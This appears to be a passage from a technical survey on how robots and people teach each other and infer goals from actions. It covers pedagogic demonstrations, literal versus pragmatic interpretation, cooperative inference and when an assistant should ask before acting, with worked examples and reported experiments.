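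Teaching also helps when the person makes mistakes. In a test with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired several kinds of simulated person with several kinds of robot. On average across the robots, a person who taught got the right dish 94 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent if she sometimes chose badly. For a person who acted as if alone, the figures were 70 and 41 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues found a similar gap in their own simulated kitchen, which also had four recipes. When the person made few mistakes (β = 5 in the model of human error introduced earlier), the pedagogic pair succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the non-pedagogic pair 46 per cent. When she made many (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because a very erratic teacher conveys little. In all these simulations, the "person" is a program that computes the value of each move exactly.

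### Choosing a demonstration

For paperclips, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could check every possibility. Longer tasks have too many possible paths, so they propose an approximate rule for cases in which the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as closeness to particular spots on a map. If $\phi(\tau)$ stands for the feature totals along a path $\tau$, the demonstrator chooses the path

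$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau\; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the path's reward. In the second, $\phi_\theta$ stands for the average totals that the learner would expect from someone whose true weights are θ. The learner infers the weights by matching totals, so a path whose totals are close to $\phi_\theta$ brings it close to the true weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up for a clearer lesson.

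Suppose each step at spot A is worth 1 and each step at spot B is worth 0.8, and the learner expects someone with these preferences to spend about five steps at A and four at B. A demonstrator who spends all nine steps at A earns 9, but the squared distance from the expected totals is 4² + 4² = 32. If she spends five steps at A, one walking and three at B, she earns only 7.4, but the squared distance is 1. Each path's score is its reward minus η times the squared distance. When η = 0.1, the scores are 5.8 and 7.3, so she visits both spots. When η = 0.01, they are 8.68 and 7.39, so she stays at A and the learner gets no sign that B is worth anything.

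Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a grid. For the first half of each run, the demonstrator steered a robot, and a learning algorithm estimated the reward function from the demonstration. For the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted on that estimate. They compared instructive demonstrations with expert ones for 500 randomly drawn reward functions, using versions of the task with 3 and 10 features. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates in both versions. In one illustrated run, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

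The experiments also varied how competent the learner expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the learner expected moderately noisy behaviour. A learner that expects random moves can infer nothing from them. One that expects perfect moves predicts the same path for many reward functions, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is true.

### How people demonstrate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations designed for fast learning instead of maximum reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), tested whether people change what they do when they are trying to teach. In their model, an observer who sees a path $j$ uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each reward function $R$, on the assumption that the actor is simply doing the task. A person who is showing chooses a path according to

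$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}},$$

where a higher α means that she more reliably picks the most informative path. The formula has no separate term for the reward earned along the way, which makes it closer to optimal teaching than to the paperclips game, although it covers only paths that someone doing the task might plausibly take.

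In the model, a demonstrator favours some routes over others even when they end in the same place. Suppose goal X is to the upper left of the starting point and goal Y to the upper right, each two moves away. Someone who wants X can go left and then up, or up and then left, and does each 45 per cent of the time. Someone who wants Y ends up at X by mistake 8 per cent of the time by going up first and 2 per cent by going left first. An observer who sees someone reach X by going left first is therefore 96 per cent sure that X was the goal, compared with 85 per cent if the person went up first. With α = 10, a person showing the way to X would go left first about 77 per cent of the time. A supplement to *Showing versus Doing* proves in general that, when there are two goals, a demonstrator who is showing prefers the route that would be less likely under the other goal.

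For their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Each participant moved through a grid with three possible goals and always knew which one was correct. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching it. The "showing" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who would see their moves but did not know the goal, did on the task. For two of the goals, the showing group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times in three attempts, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often, perhaps to signal that they were now heading straight for it.

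The second experiment used rewards that a learner could carry over to a new situation. Sixty people, 58 of whom were included in the analysis, crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per visit, which made eight possible combinations, and participants knew which one applied. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it to a partner walked across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for teaching. It recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing.

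The two groups won about the same number of points, because stepping on safe tiles lost them no points. The experiment therefore shows that people add information when doing so takes little more than time, but not whether they would give up reward to do it, as the person does in the paperclips game.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues returned to the coloured tiles with a fuller model, in which the demonstrator cares about both reward and what the observer comes to believe. A model of a demonstrator who cares only about reward fitted the people who were doing the task but not those who were showing it. The task and the number of participants match those of the 2016 study, and the data appear to be the same, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper did add a test in which new observers judged from the 464 recorded demonstrations which colours were safe. The odds of a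 correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high after a showing demonstration as after a doing one. In a further task, some tiles let the player jump over danger but did not always work, so a demonstrator could teach what the tiles did by taking a risky jump. The fuller model also captured how people communicated this kind of causal knowledge.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with simulated robots. They told participants that one robot was a student that expected teaching and the other an observer that did not. Many participants reported behaving the same way with both, and one said that with either robot she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". Ten of the twelve had a technical background, so the result may not carry over to other users.

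People who want to teach can still teach badly if they misjudge what the learner knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue in the other. Teachers in this situation tend to keep sorting red and blue cards when the learner needs evidence that shape and number do not matter. Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that estimates what the teacher thinks it knows. When it detects a mismatch, it can say that it understands the rule may be about shape but could still be about fill. Among the 30 people whose data they analysed, this learner elicited significantly more informative cards from teachers than a learner without the estimate. The study used a sorting rule rather than a shared task, but the cook who misjudges her robot's prior has the same problem.

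### When the machine is the informed agent

A robot sometimes knows a goal that the person beside it does not, such as which of two cups its arm is reaching for. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied such movements in 2013, in work that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as analogous to their own demonstration rule. A *predictable* motion is the one an observer would expect after learning the goal, usually a nearly straight reach. A *legible* motion lets the observer infer the goal from the first part of the movement, so the arm might swing wide of the other cup. Predictability depends on the probability of the path given the goal, and legibility on the probability of the goal given the path so far. A helper robot's legible reach lets the person see early which cup to leave alone.

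In other work, robots teach people the reward function behind the robots' behaviour. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a simulated taxi that receives a penalty of 1 for every move and an unknown penalty for driving through mud. If the taxi takes a detour that adds two moves to avoid the mud, a viewer can conclude that the mud penalty is at least 2. If it drives through mud elsewhere to save four moves, the penalty is at most 4. Each demonstration rules out part of the range, and which one helps more depends on what the viewer already believes. Someone who thinks the mud penalty is 10 already expects the detour and learns nothing from it, but will learn from seeing the taxi drive through the mud.

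An algorithm called SCOT chooses the demonstrations that most narrow the range of possible goals for an ideal learner. People are not ideal learners, but modelling their beliefs has had mixed results. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that choosing demonstrations with a model of people's beliefs improved their performance on difficult tests but lowered it on easy ones. The method in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) also tests the learner. It keeps a set of guesses about what the person believes, reweights them after each demonstration and test answer, and picks further demonstrations to fill the gaps the tests reveal. Narayan added deliberately wrong demonstrations for people to correct. The findings suggest that correcting these demonstrations and explaining their reasoning aloud helped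 people remember the robot's policy for longer.

A robot that teaches a joint skill must also decide how much of the work to leave to the student. *COACH* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the student's skill as a hidden state that the robot estimates from performance. The robot divides the task into sub-skills and gives each student a proficiency α and each sub-skill a difficulty β. The probability that the student has mastered a sub-skill is $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)})$, which is 50 per cent when α equals β and 73 per cent when α is one unit higher. The robot then has the student practise the sub-skill in which it expects the most improvement.

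Yu and colleagues tried this with 20 people in a cooking video game. Each played five training games with one of three robot teachers, then one game with an unfamiliar partner. In that last game, students of the adaptive teacher scored higher than students of a teacher that acted randomly or one that always helped as much as it could. Students of the always-helpful teacher did worst. Only 17 per cent of them found an efficient way to pass ingredients across a table, because the robot's adjustments left them little reason to look for one. Its help raised the score in training but not afterwards, the reverse of the person's choice to make one of each at θ = 0.49. In a second study, 21 people tilted a maze board together with a real robot. The adaptive teacher's students again improved most, though their lead over the always-helpful teacher's students was not statistically significant. With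 about seven people per group, both studies are only suggestive.

For human teachers, predicting a learner's mistakes seems to matter as much as knowing the subject. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which students improved more on test questions when their teachers could predict the most common wrong answer. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that language models infer students' misconceptions and adapt to them better than simple baselines do, but less well than methods that model misconceptions explicitly.

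Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, trained a language model to make such estimates while teaching mathematics. Its students were smaller language models of seven types. Six types each responded to only one kind of help, such as a worked step or a comparison of two approaches, and the seventh had no preference. The teacher could not see a student's type and was rewarded only for the student's improvement on a test. The students answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly without help, 48.6 per cent after lessons from the untrained teacher, and 69.0 per cent after lessons from the trained one. A teacher trained only on students with no preference raised the score to 52.0 per cent, so most of the gain from training came from practice with students who needed different kinds of help.

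The simulated students made the teacher's estimation problem easier than it would be with people. When a lesson did not suit them, it had no effect, and they gave a scripted reply explaining why, for instance by asking for a step-by-step plan. Human teachers who compared responses preferred the trained model to the untrained one 79.6 per cent of the time, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how much human students learned from the trained model.

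## Interpreting the actions of an agent that may be teaching

A delivery robot follows a woman across a park. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may use the grass. The woman knows whether it may, and she stays on the pavement. What the robot can infer from her choice depends on whether she was only walking or was also trying to show it where it may go.

Consider a robot that sees a person take the pavement instead of the grass, when she knows whether walking on the grass is allowed. *Literal interpretation* means reading an action as if the actor were working alone. If the grass is fine, both routes suit her equally well, so she takes the pavement half the time. If the grass is off limits, she always takes the pavement. A literal robot that starts from even odds therefore puts the probability that the grass is fine at (½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × 1), or one third.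 *Pragmatic interpretation* assumes that the actor chose the action to inform. To show that the grass is fine, she would have walked on it, because that would settle the question. She did not, so a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is off limits.

Milli and Dragan, whose example this is, point out that either robot can be wrong about her. If she was only walking, the pragmatic robot has concluded too much. If she was teaching, the literal robot has concluded too little. (They call the second robot "pedagogic", but most other work calls it pragmatic.)

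The word comes from linguistics. If someone looks at three apples and says that some of them are red, the literal meaning allows that all of them are. Listeners usually infer that not all are red, because the speaker could have said "all". In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared two models of this reasoning with the bets that listeners placed in an earlier experiment. Both models reproduced the inference from "some" to "not all".

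### When each agent models the other

A teacher who expects a pragmatic learner may choose differently from one who expects a literal learner, and that gives the learner a reason to change its interpretation again. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, describe where this back-and-forth ends with two equations that must hold together:

$$P_L(\theta\mid a)=\frac{P_T(a\mid\theta)\,P_{L_0}(\theta)}{P_L(a)},\qquad P_T(a\mid\theta)=\frac{P_L(\theta\mid a)\,P_{T_0}(a)}{P_T(\theta)}.$$

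Here $P_L(\theta\mid a)$ is the learner's belief in the goal θ after seeing the action $a$, and $P_T(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the teacher picks $a$ to convey θ. $P_{L_0}$ and $P_{T_0}$ are their priors, and the denominators make the probabilities sum to 1. The first equation is Bayes' rule. In the second, the teacher favours actions that lead the learner to the true goal. Reasoning that satisfies both equations is called *cooperative inference*.

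Yang and colleagues solve the equations by starting with a simple rule for one agent, working out the other agent's rule from it, and repeating. Here are the first rounds in the park, starting with a person who is only walking.

| Round | Chance that she takes the pavement when the grass is fine | Robot's probability that the grass is fine, after seeing her on the pavement | Average probability the robot gives to the truth |
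|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

In the limit, she always walks on the grass when that is allowed, so staying on the pavement always means the grass is off limits. A teacher who picks the most informative route reaches this behavior in one step.

Yang and colleagues proved that the process converges when there are as many actions as goals and each goal can be paired with a different action that is possible under it. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) extended this to any finite numbers of goals and actions. Both results assume uniform priors.

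Convergence does not guarantee that the agents understand each other. Yang and colleagues showed that, with equal numbers of goals and actions, communication becomes perfect exactly when the goals and actions can be paired one-to-one in only one way. The park has only one such pairing, because the alternative would have her walk on forbidden grass. If she were equally likely to take either route whatever the rule, there would be two pairings, and the robot would give the two rules even odds in every round. The agents would then need a convention to choose between the pairings.

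Perfect communication also depends on her never making a mistake. Suppose she strays onto forbidden grass one time in a hundred. Both pairings are then possible, though one is much more likely. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove that the process preserves a certain ratio, here (0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 99. If $x$ is the final probability of a correct reading, then $x^2/(1-x)^2 = 99$, so $x$ is about 0.91. This is much better than the 0.66 she would get with literal interpretation, but further rounds will not raise it.

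In cooperative inference, the agents care only about accuracy. Fisac and colleagues adapted this to assistance games, in which the person cares about the reward instead. Her choice depends on what the robot will believe, and the robot's beliefs depend on how she chooses, so their method solves for both together at every step, working backward from the end of the task.

In one example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to chop spinach, so it switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same moves but sticks with salad.

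Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested the idea with simulated robot arms that stack blocks into 35 possible arrangements. Suppose a green and a red block are together, a blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. Moving the blue block would put it near both of the others, so it is clearer to move the green block to the blue one. Learning was fastest when the teacher had trained to avoid ambiguous demonstrations and the learner was pragmatic. However, their "pragmatic" learner earns extra reward during training whenever it can infer its own goal from its own movements. It does not assume that the teacher is teaching, so the result only indirectly supports pragmatic interpretation as defined here.

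### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a stronger argument for pragmatic interpretation. They show that a literal robot can be unable to learn the goal from an action, even if the person acts perfectly.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, both of which include the first two blocks, stacked one on top of the other. Placing both remaining blocks beside the stack finishes the wide shape, while placing one beside it and one on top, in either order, finishes the tall shape. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

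A literal robot asks what someone building alone would do. If she wanted the wide shape, she would have to put the next block beside the tower. If she wanted the tall one, she could start with either block, so she would put it beside the tower half the time. If $b$ is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape and she puts her block beside the tower, its new belief is

$$\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

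When $b$ = 0.25, 2$b$/(1 + $b$) is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes that shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its own block beside the tower. A person who wants the wide shape therefore gets the wrong one whatever she does. This happens whenever $b$ is below ⅓, the value at which 2$b$/(1 + $b$) equals one half.

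Making the person more rational doesn't help. The ½ in the formula does not come from mistakes. It comes from a tie between two equally good moves, and an ideally rational person working alone has no reason to prefer one of them. More generally, suppose that $k$ moves are best for the true goal, and that all of them are among the $m$ moves that are best for another goal. One of those moves can then raise a rational person's goal no higher than

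$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k(1-b)}.$$

The robot learns nothing if $k$ and $m$ are equal, as with the first block, which a builder of either shape would place. The park example has the same structure as the third block. With $b$ = ½, the formula gives the literal robot a probability of ⅔ that the grass is off limits.

The ceiling limits what one action can convey, but the robot can learn more from several. If the woman in the park crosses five times, choosing afresh each time, and always keeps to the pavement, the literal robot's probability that the grass is fine falls to 1/33, or about 3 per cent. In the building game, the person cannot act again before the robot's next move completes the shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person cannot correct it in time.

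### Breaking the ceiling with one round of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through four levels, labeled H0, R1, H2 and R3. H0 is a person who works alone. R1 is a literal robot that assumes it is watching H0 and usually makes the move that looks best. H2 is a person who predicts how R1 will respond and chooses accordingly. R3 is the robot that actually acts. It uses the other three only in its calculations, and it interprets the person's move as H2's.

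Suppose that $b$ = 0.25 and that each correctly placed block earns 1 point while each wrong one loses 1. If H2 puts her block beside the tower, R1 assigns probability 0.4 to the wide shape. R1 then expects another block beside the tower to be worth 0.8 points and a block on top to be worth 1.2. If we apply the model of human error from earlier sections to the robot, with β = 1, R1 puts its block beside the tower 40 per cent of the time. If H2 puts her block on top, R1 puts its own beside the tower 88 per cent of the time. H2's expected rewards are therefore as follows.

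| Her move | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| beside the tower | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put her block on top, because R1 is more likely to understand it. This breaks the tie, so R3 can take a block beside the tower as a sign that she wants the wide shape. How sure R3 becomes depends on how rational it thinks she is (β). Its belief in the wide shape rises from 25 per cent to 55 per cent at β = 2 and to 86 per cent at β = 5, and it approaches certainty as β grows.

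Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for rational agents, this single round of best responses is optimal under two conditions, so a fifth and sixth level could not improve on it when both hold. First, none of H2's best moves for one goal can also be a best move for another. Second, her signal and the robot's best reply must together earn as much as a team in which both knew the goal from the start. No joint policy can earn more than such a team, so one that matches it for every goal must be optimal. The building game meets both conditions, because either shape can still earn the full 2 points. The office-supplies game meets neither, because it offers the person only three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and teaching there can reduce her reward.

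Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, so a robot can check them while it works. In the block-building tests, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling as β rose, while the pragmatic robot's rose above one half and approached certainty across a range of priors. These beliefs were computed without human participants.

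It is less clear whether real people would send the signal. The tie breaks only because R1 sometimes makes the move it estimates to be worse. If R1 always made its best move, it would complete the tall shape whatever the person did, and her two moves would be tied again. If R1 is very reliable but not perfect, with a β of 10, a person who wants the wide shape gains only 0.036 points by placing her block beside the tower. With a β of 5 herself, she would place it there 54 per cent of the time, and she would need a β of about 128 to do so 99 per cent of the time.

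*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) describes the resulting assistant as "corrigible by design". That is true for anyone who knows how the robot will interpret each move, whether or not she worked this out by the same reasoning. People may well find the signal obvious for simpler reasons, such as that only the tall shape has a third layer, but the proof does not show that they do.

### Why a literal robot can be safer

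Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the mistake of interpreting a non-teacher pragmatically is at least as bad as the mistake of interpreting a teacher literally.

Write $H_L$ for a person who is only doing the task and $R_L$ for the literal robot, which is the best response to her. $H_P$ is a person who adapts to the literal robot, and $R_P$ is the pragmatic robot, the best response to $H_P$. If $U$ is the team's payoff, then

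$$U(H_P,R_P)\;\ge\;U(H_P,R_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,R_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,R_P).$$

The first inequality holds because no robot does better with $H_P$ than $R_P$. The second holds because $H_P$ has adapted to the literal robot $R_L$, so she does at least as well with it as $H_L$ does. She need not adapt perfectly, as long as adapting does not make the team do worse. The third holds because no robot does better with $H_L$ than $R_L$. The two mismatched teams, $H_P$ with $R_L$ and $H_L$ with $R_P$, therefore rank second and last.

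The park example shows how large the gap can be. After watching her cross, the robot must decide whether it may use the grass. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but the robot can ask first and earn 0.9. If it saw her on the pavement, the literal robot asks, because guessing would earn only ⅔ on average, while the pragmatic robot decides without asking.

| Team | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits | Average |
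|---|---|---|---|
| pragmatic robot, teaching person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| literal robot, teaching person | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| literal robot, person only walking | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| pragmatic robot, person only walking | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Which robot is better to build depends on what share of people teach and on the payoffs, so the choice does not follow from the theorem alone. With these payoffs, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than 78 per cent of people teach. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 14 per cent, because the literal robot asks so often.

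Other work on wrong models of people also suggests that some errors do more harm than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because she could not properly judge the cheaper one, a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst cases a robot learns the opposite of what the person wants, but other errors are much less harmful, so a designer may be able to favour those. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny biases, if chosen maliciously, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

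### Testing both robots on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. For each demonstration, each robot selected the reward function it rated most likely from eight possibilities.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage with teachers, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the model of teaching exactly. The advantage therefore disappeared because real teachers differed from the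 model.

Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences between people. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who had been asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and only doing the task from one step to the next. An even mixture fitted the group best, but the best mixture varied a lot between individuals.

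This explains only part of the result. Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would have outperformed the literal one in simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixture model of people, which predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. In their example, an action is ambiguous between two goals, and it appears three times in the data, once from a person with the first goal and twice from people with the second. One model correctly gives the action a probability of 1/3 under each goal, so seeing it is not evidence for either. A second model wrongly gives it a probability of 2/3 under the second goal. This model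 predicts the actions worse, but it gives the true goals in those three cases a joint probability of 4/27 instead of 1/8. Its error helps because it compensates for another error in both models, which assume that the goals are equally common when the second is twice as common in the data. Correcting only one of two such errors can therefore make the robot worse at inferring goals.

Pragmatic interpretation has done better in studies of language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), live human teachers commented on what models did, and adding pragmatic reasoning to a literal model improved it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) found, across 2,772 utterances, that pragmatic interpretation helped substantially with instructions about what to do but slightly hurt with descriptions of what things are worth. An instruction covers only the situation at hand, so a listener gains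 by inferring the preferences behind it. A description already states the preferences, and the pragmatic model sometimes inferred something that contradicted the description's literal meaning.

### What the two sides dispute

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The building game lets us compare the two claims. The table shows how often each team builds the right shape when people want the wide one a quarter of the time and the robot correctly believes this.

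| Team | Wants wide | Wants tall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| pragmatic robot, teaching person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| literal robot, teaching person | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| literal robot, person acting as if alone | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| pragmatic robot, person acting as if alone | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

The overall figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the reply does not refute their theorem. But the literal robot reaches its 75 per cent by building the tall shape whatever the person does. With the pragmatic robot, a person can get either shape once she knows which move leads to it. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Milli and Dragan average over what people do, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what a person could achieve if she tried.

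They also differ on how far to trust the robot's prior. Milli and Dragan's last inequality requires the literal robot to be the best response to people who act as if alone. This is true only if the robot's prior is right. Suppose the prior is that a quarter of people want the wide shape, but half of them do. With people who never teach, the literal robot then succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the pragmatic robot 75 per cent. The pragmatic robot does better whenever more than a third of people want the shape that is unlikely under the robot's prior. This supports the reply in cases where the prior is badly wrong, but not its broader claim that pragmatic interpretation gives people more control regardless of how they behave.

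The second inequality, which requires the teacher to have adapted to the literal learner, is also open to dispute, because a teacher may have adapted to somebody else. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) simulated learners trying to learn a language from a speaker who relied on pragmatic inference. Learners who interpreted everything literally struggled, and those who modelled the speaker did significantly better. Such a speaker leaves out what a competent listener would fill in but a literal beginner can't. The simulations also give some support to caution, since even sophisticated listeners benefited from explicit, literal language when their vocabulary did not quite match the speaker's.

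Wang, Wang and colleagues found that agents who carry the mutual modelling to its limit cope better with small differences in their assumptions than agents who stop after one step. They also found that these differences do more harm the more strictly each agent picks only the best option. In the extreme case, two agents with slightly different assumptions can end up with completely mismatched interpretations. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method stops after one round and assumes nearly perfect choices, so it may be sensitive to such differences for both reasons, although their model also includes rewards and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

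Existing experiments cannot settle the matter. Milli and Dragan used recorded demonstrations, so nobody could react to a robot's mistake, and their robots did not start with a wrong prior. A better test would have people play the building game for many rounds with either a literal or a pragmatic robot. Only some would know that the robot is trying to learn what they want, and the robot's prior would be right for half of them and wrong for the rest. If people keep placing blocks as if alone after the pragmatic robot has misread them, the literal robot should keep its lead wherever the prior is right. If they soon learn to put the block on top for the tall shape, the pragmatic robot should overtake the literal one, with the largest gains on the shape that the robot considers unlikely.

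Some evidence suggests that people do adjust their teaching to the learner. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* compared live teaching with replays of comments made to other learners. Overall, the models learned about equally well from both, but live teaching became more useful over the rounds as teachers responded to what the learner had just done.

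## Helping before the goal is certain

Even a robot that interprets its partner's actions well will be unsure of the goal for part of the task. In the meantime, it can act on its best guess, do something that helps under every likely goal, move to where it can see more, ask, or wait.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Suppose a woman is walking towards one of two locked rooms, and a robot can bring her one key. The right key saves her 6 steps. The wrong key costs her 4, because she walks over to the robot and then has to turn back. Answering a question takes her as long as 1 step. If the robot gives the likelier room a probability of $p$, bringing that room's key saves her an average of

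$$6p-4(1-p)=10p-4$$

steps. Asking first saves her 6 − 1 = 5 steps, whichever room she wants. Guessing is therefore better only when $p$ is above 0.9. At $p$ = 0.8, the robot would guess right four times out of five, but a guess saves only 4 steps on average, so it should still ask.

More generally, if the right help saves $s$ steps, the wrong help wastes $w$ and a question takes $c$, guessing is better than asking when $p$ is above $1-c/(s+w)$. If the woman is on the phone and a question takes 3 steps, the threshold falls to 0.7. If the wrong key wastes 14 steps and a question takes 1, it rises to 0.95.

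The table compares all five options when the two rooms are equally likely, with some added assumptions.

| What the robot does | Added assumption | Average steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| brings one of the keys | none | 1 |
| opens a door on the way to both rooms | this saves 3 steps in either case | 3 |
| moves to where it can see which way she turns | this reveals the room but delays the help by 2 steps | 4 |
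| watches two more moves, then asks only if they conflict | each move points to the right room 80 per cent of the time, and the delay costs half a step | 4.78 |
| asks at once | none | 5 |

If watching took no steps, it would save 5.28 steps, more than asking immediately would. Watching would also be the best option if a question took 3 steps, since asking immediately would then save only 3 steps, no more than opening the shared door.

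In decision theory, the *value of information* is the improvement an answer is expected to bring. It is different from the amount of uncertainty the answer removes. Suppose each room has eight numbered shelves and the robot does not know which number the woman needs. Asking for the shelf number would remove 3 bits of uncertainty, and asking for the room would remove only 1. But the shelf number does not tell the robot which key to bring, so asking for it has no value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty.

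They add that earlier work on clarifying questions usually assumes that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. Often the person can still correct it. If the woman can call out "the other one" before the robot sets off, and this takes her 1 step, a guess saves 6 steps when it is right and 5 when it is wrong. Guessing is then at least as good as asking, whatever the robot believes.

### Inferring a goal from the cost of a plan

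The robot still needs a value for $p$. Goal recognition can supply one using a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions to reach a given goal.

Ramírez and Geffner's first method, from 2009, kept every goal for which some optimal plan contained the observed actions. A person who took a small detour could therefore rule out all the goals, including her own. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, written $c(G,O)$, and of the cheapest plan that does not, written $c(G,\bar O)$. The difference between them gives the likelihood of the observations:

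$$\Delta=c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O),\qquad P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

Bayes' rule then turns the likelihoods into a belief. As in earlier sections, a higher β means that the person makes fewer mistakes.

For example, suppose a person on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and her first move is up. One possible goal is straight above her, and two others are above her to the left and right. All three have an optimal plan that starts with a move up, so the 2009 method cannot distinguish between them. But reaching the middle goal would take two extra moves if she did not start by going up, so Δ is −2. Reaching either of the other goals would take no extra moves if she started sideways, so Δ is 0. With β = 1 and equal priors, the middle goal gets a probability of 47 per cent and the others 27 per cent each.

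The method also works when the agent takes detours. In a longer example from Ramírez and Geffner, a walker wanders towards one of six goals along a path that isn't optimal for any of them. After six steps, the observed path adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.8 to the cost of reaching goal C. With β = 1, the path is about seven and a half times as likely under C as under A. The walker eventually reaches a different goal, E, which becomes the most likely only near the end.

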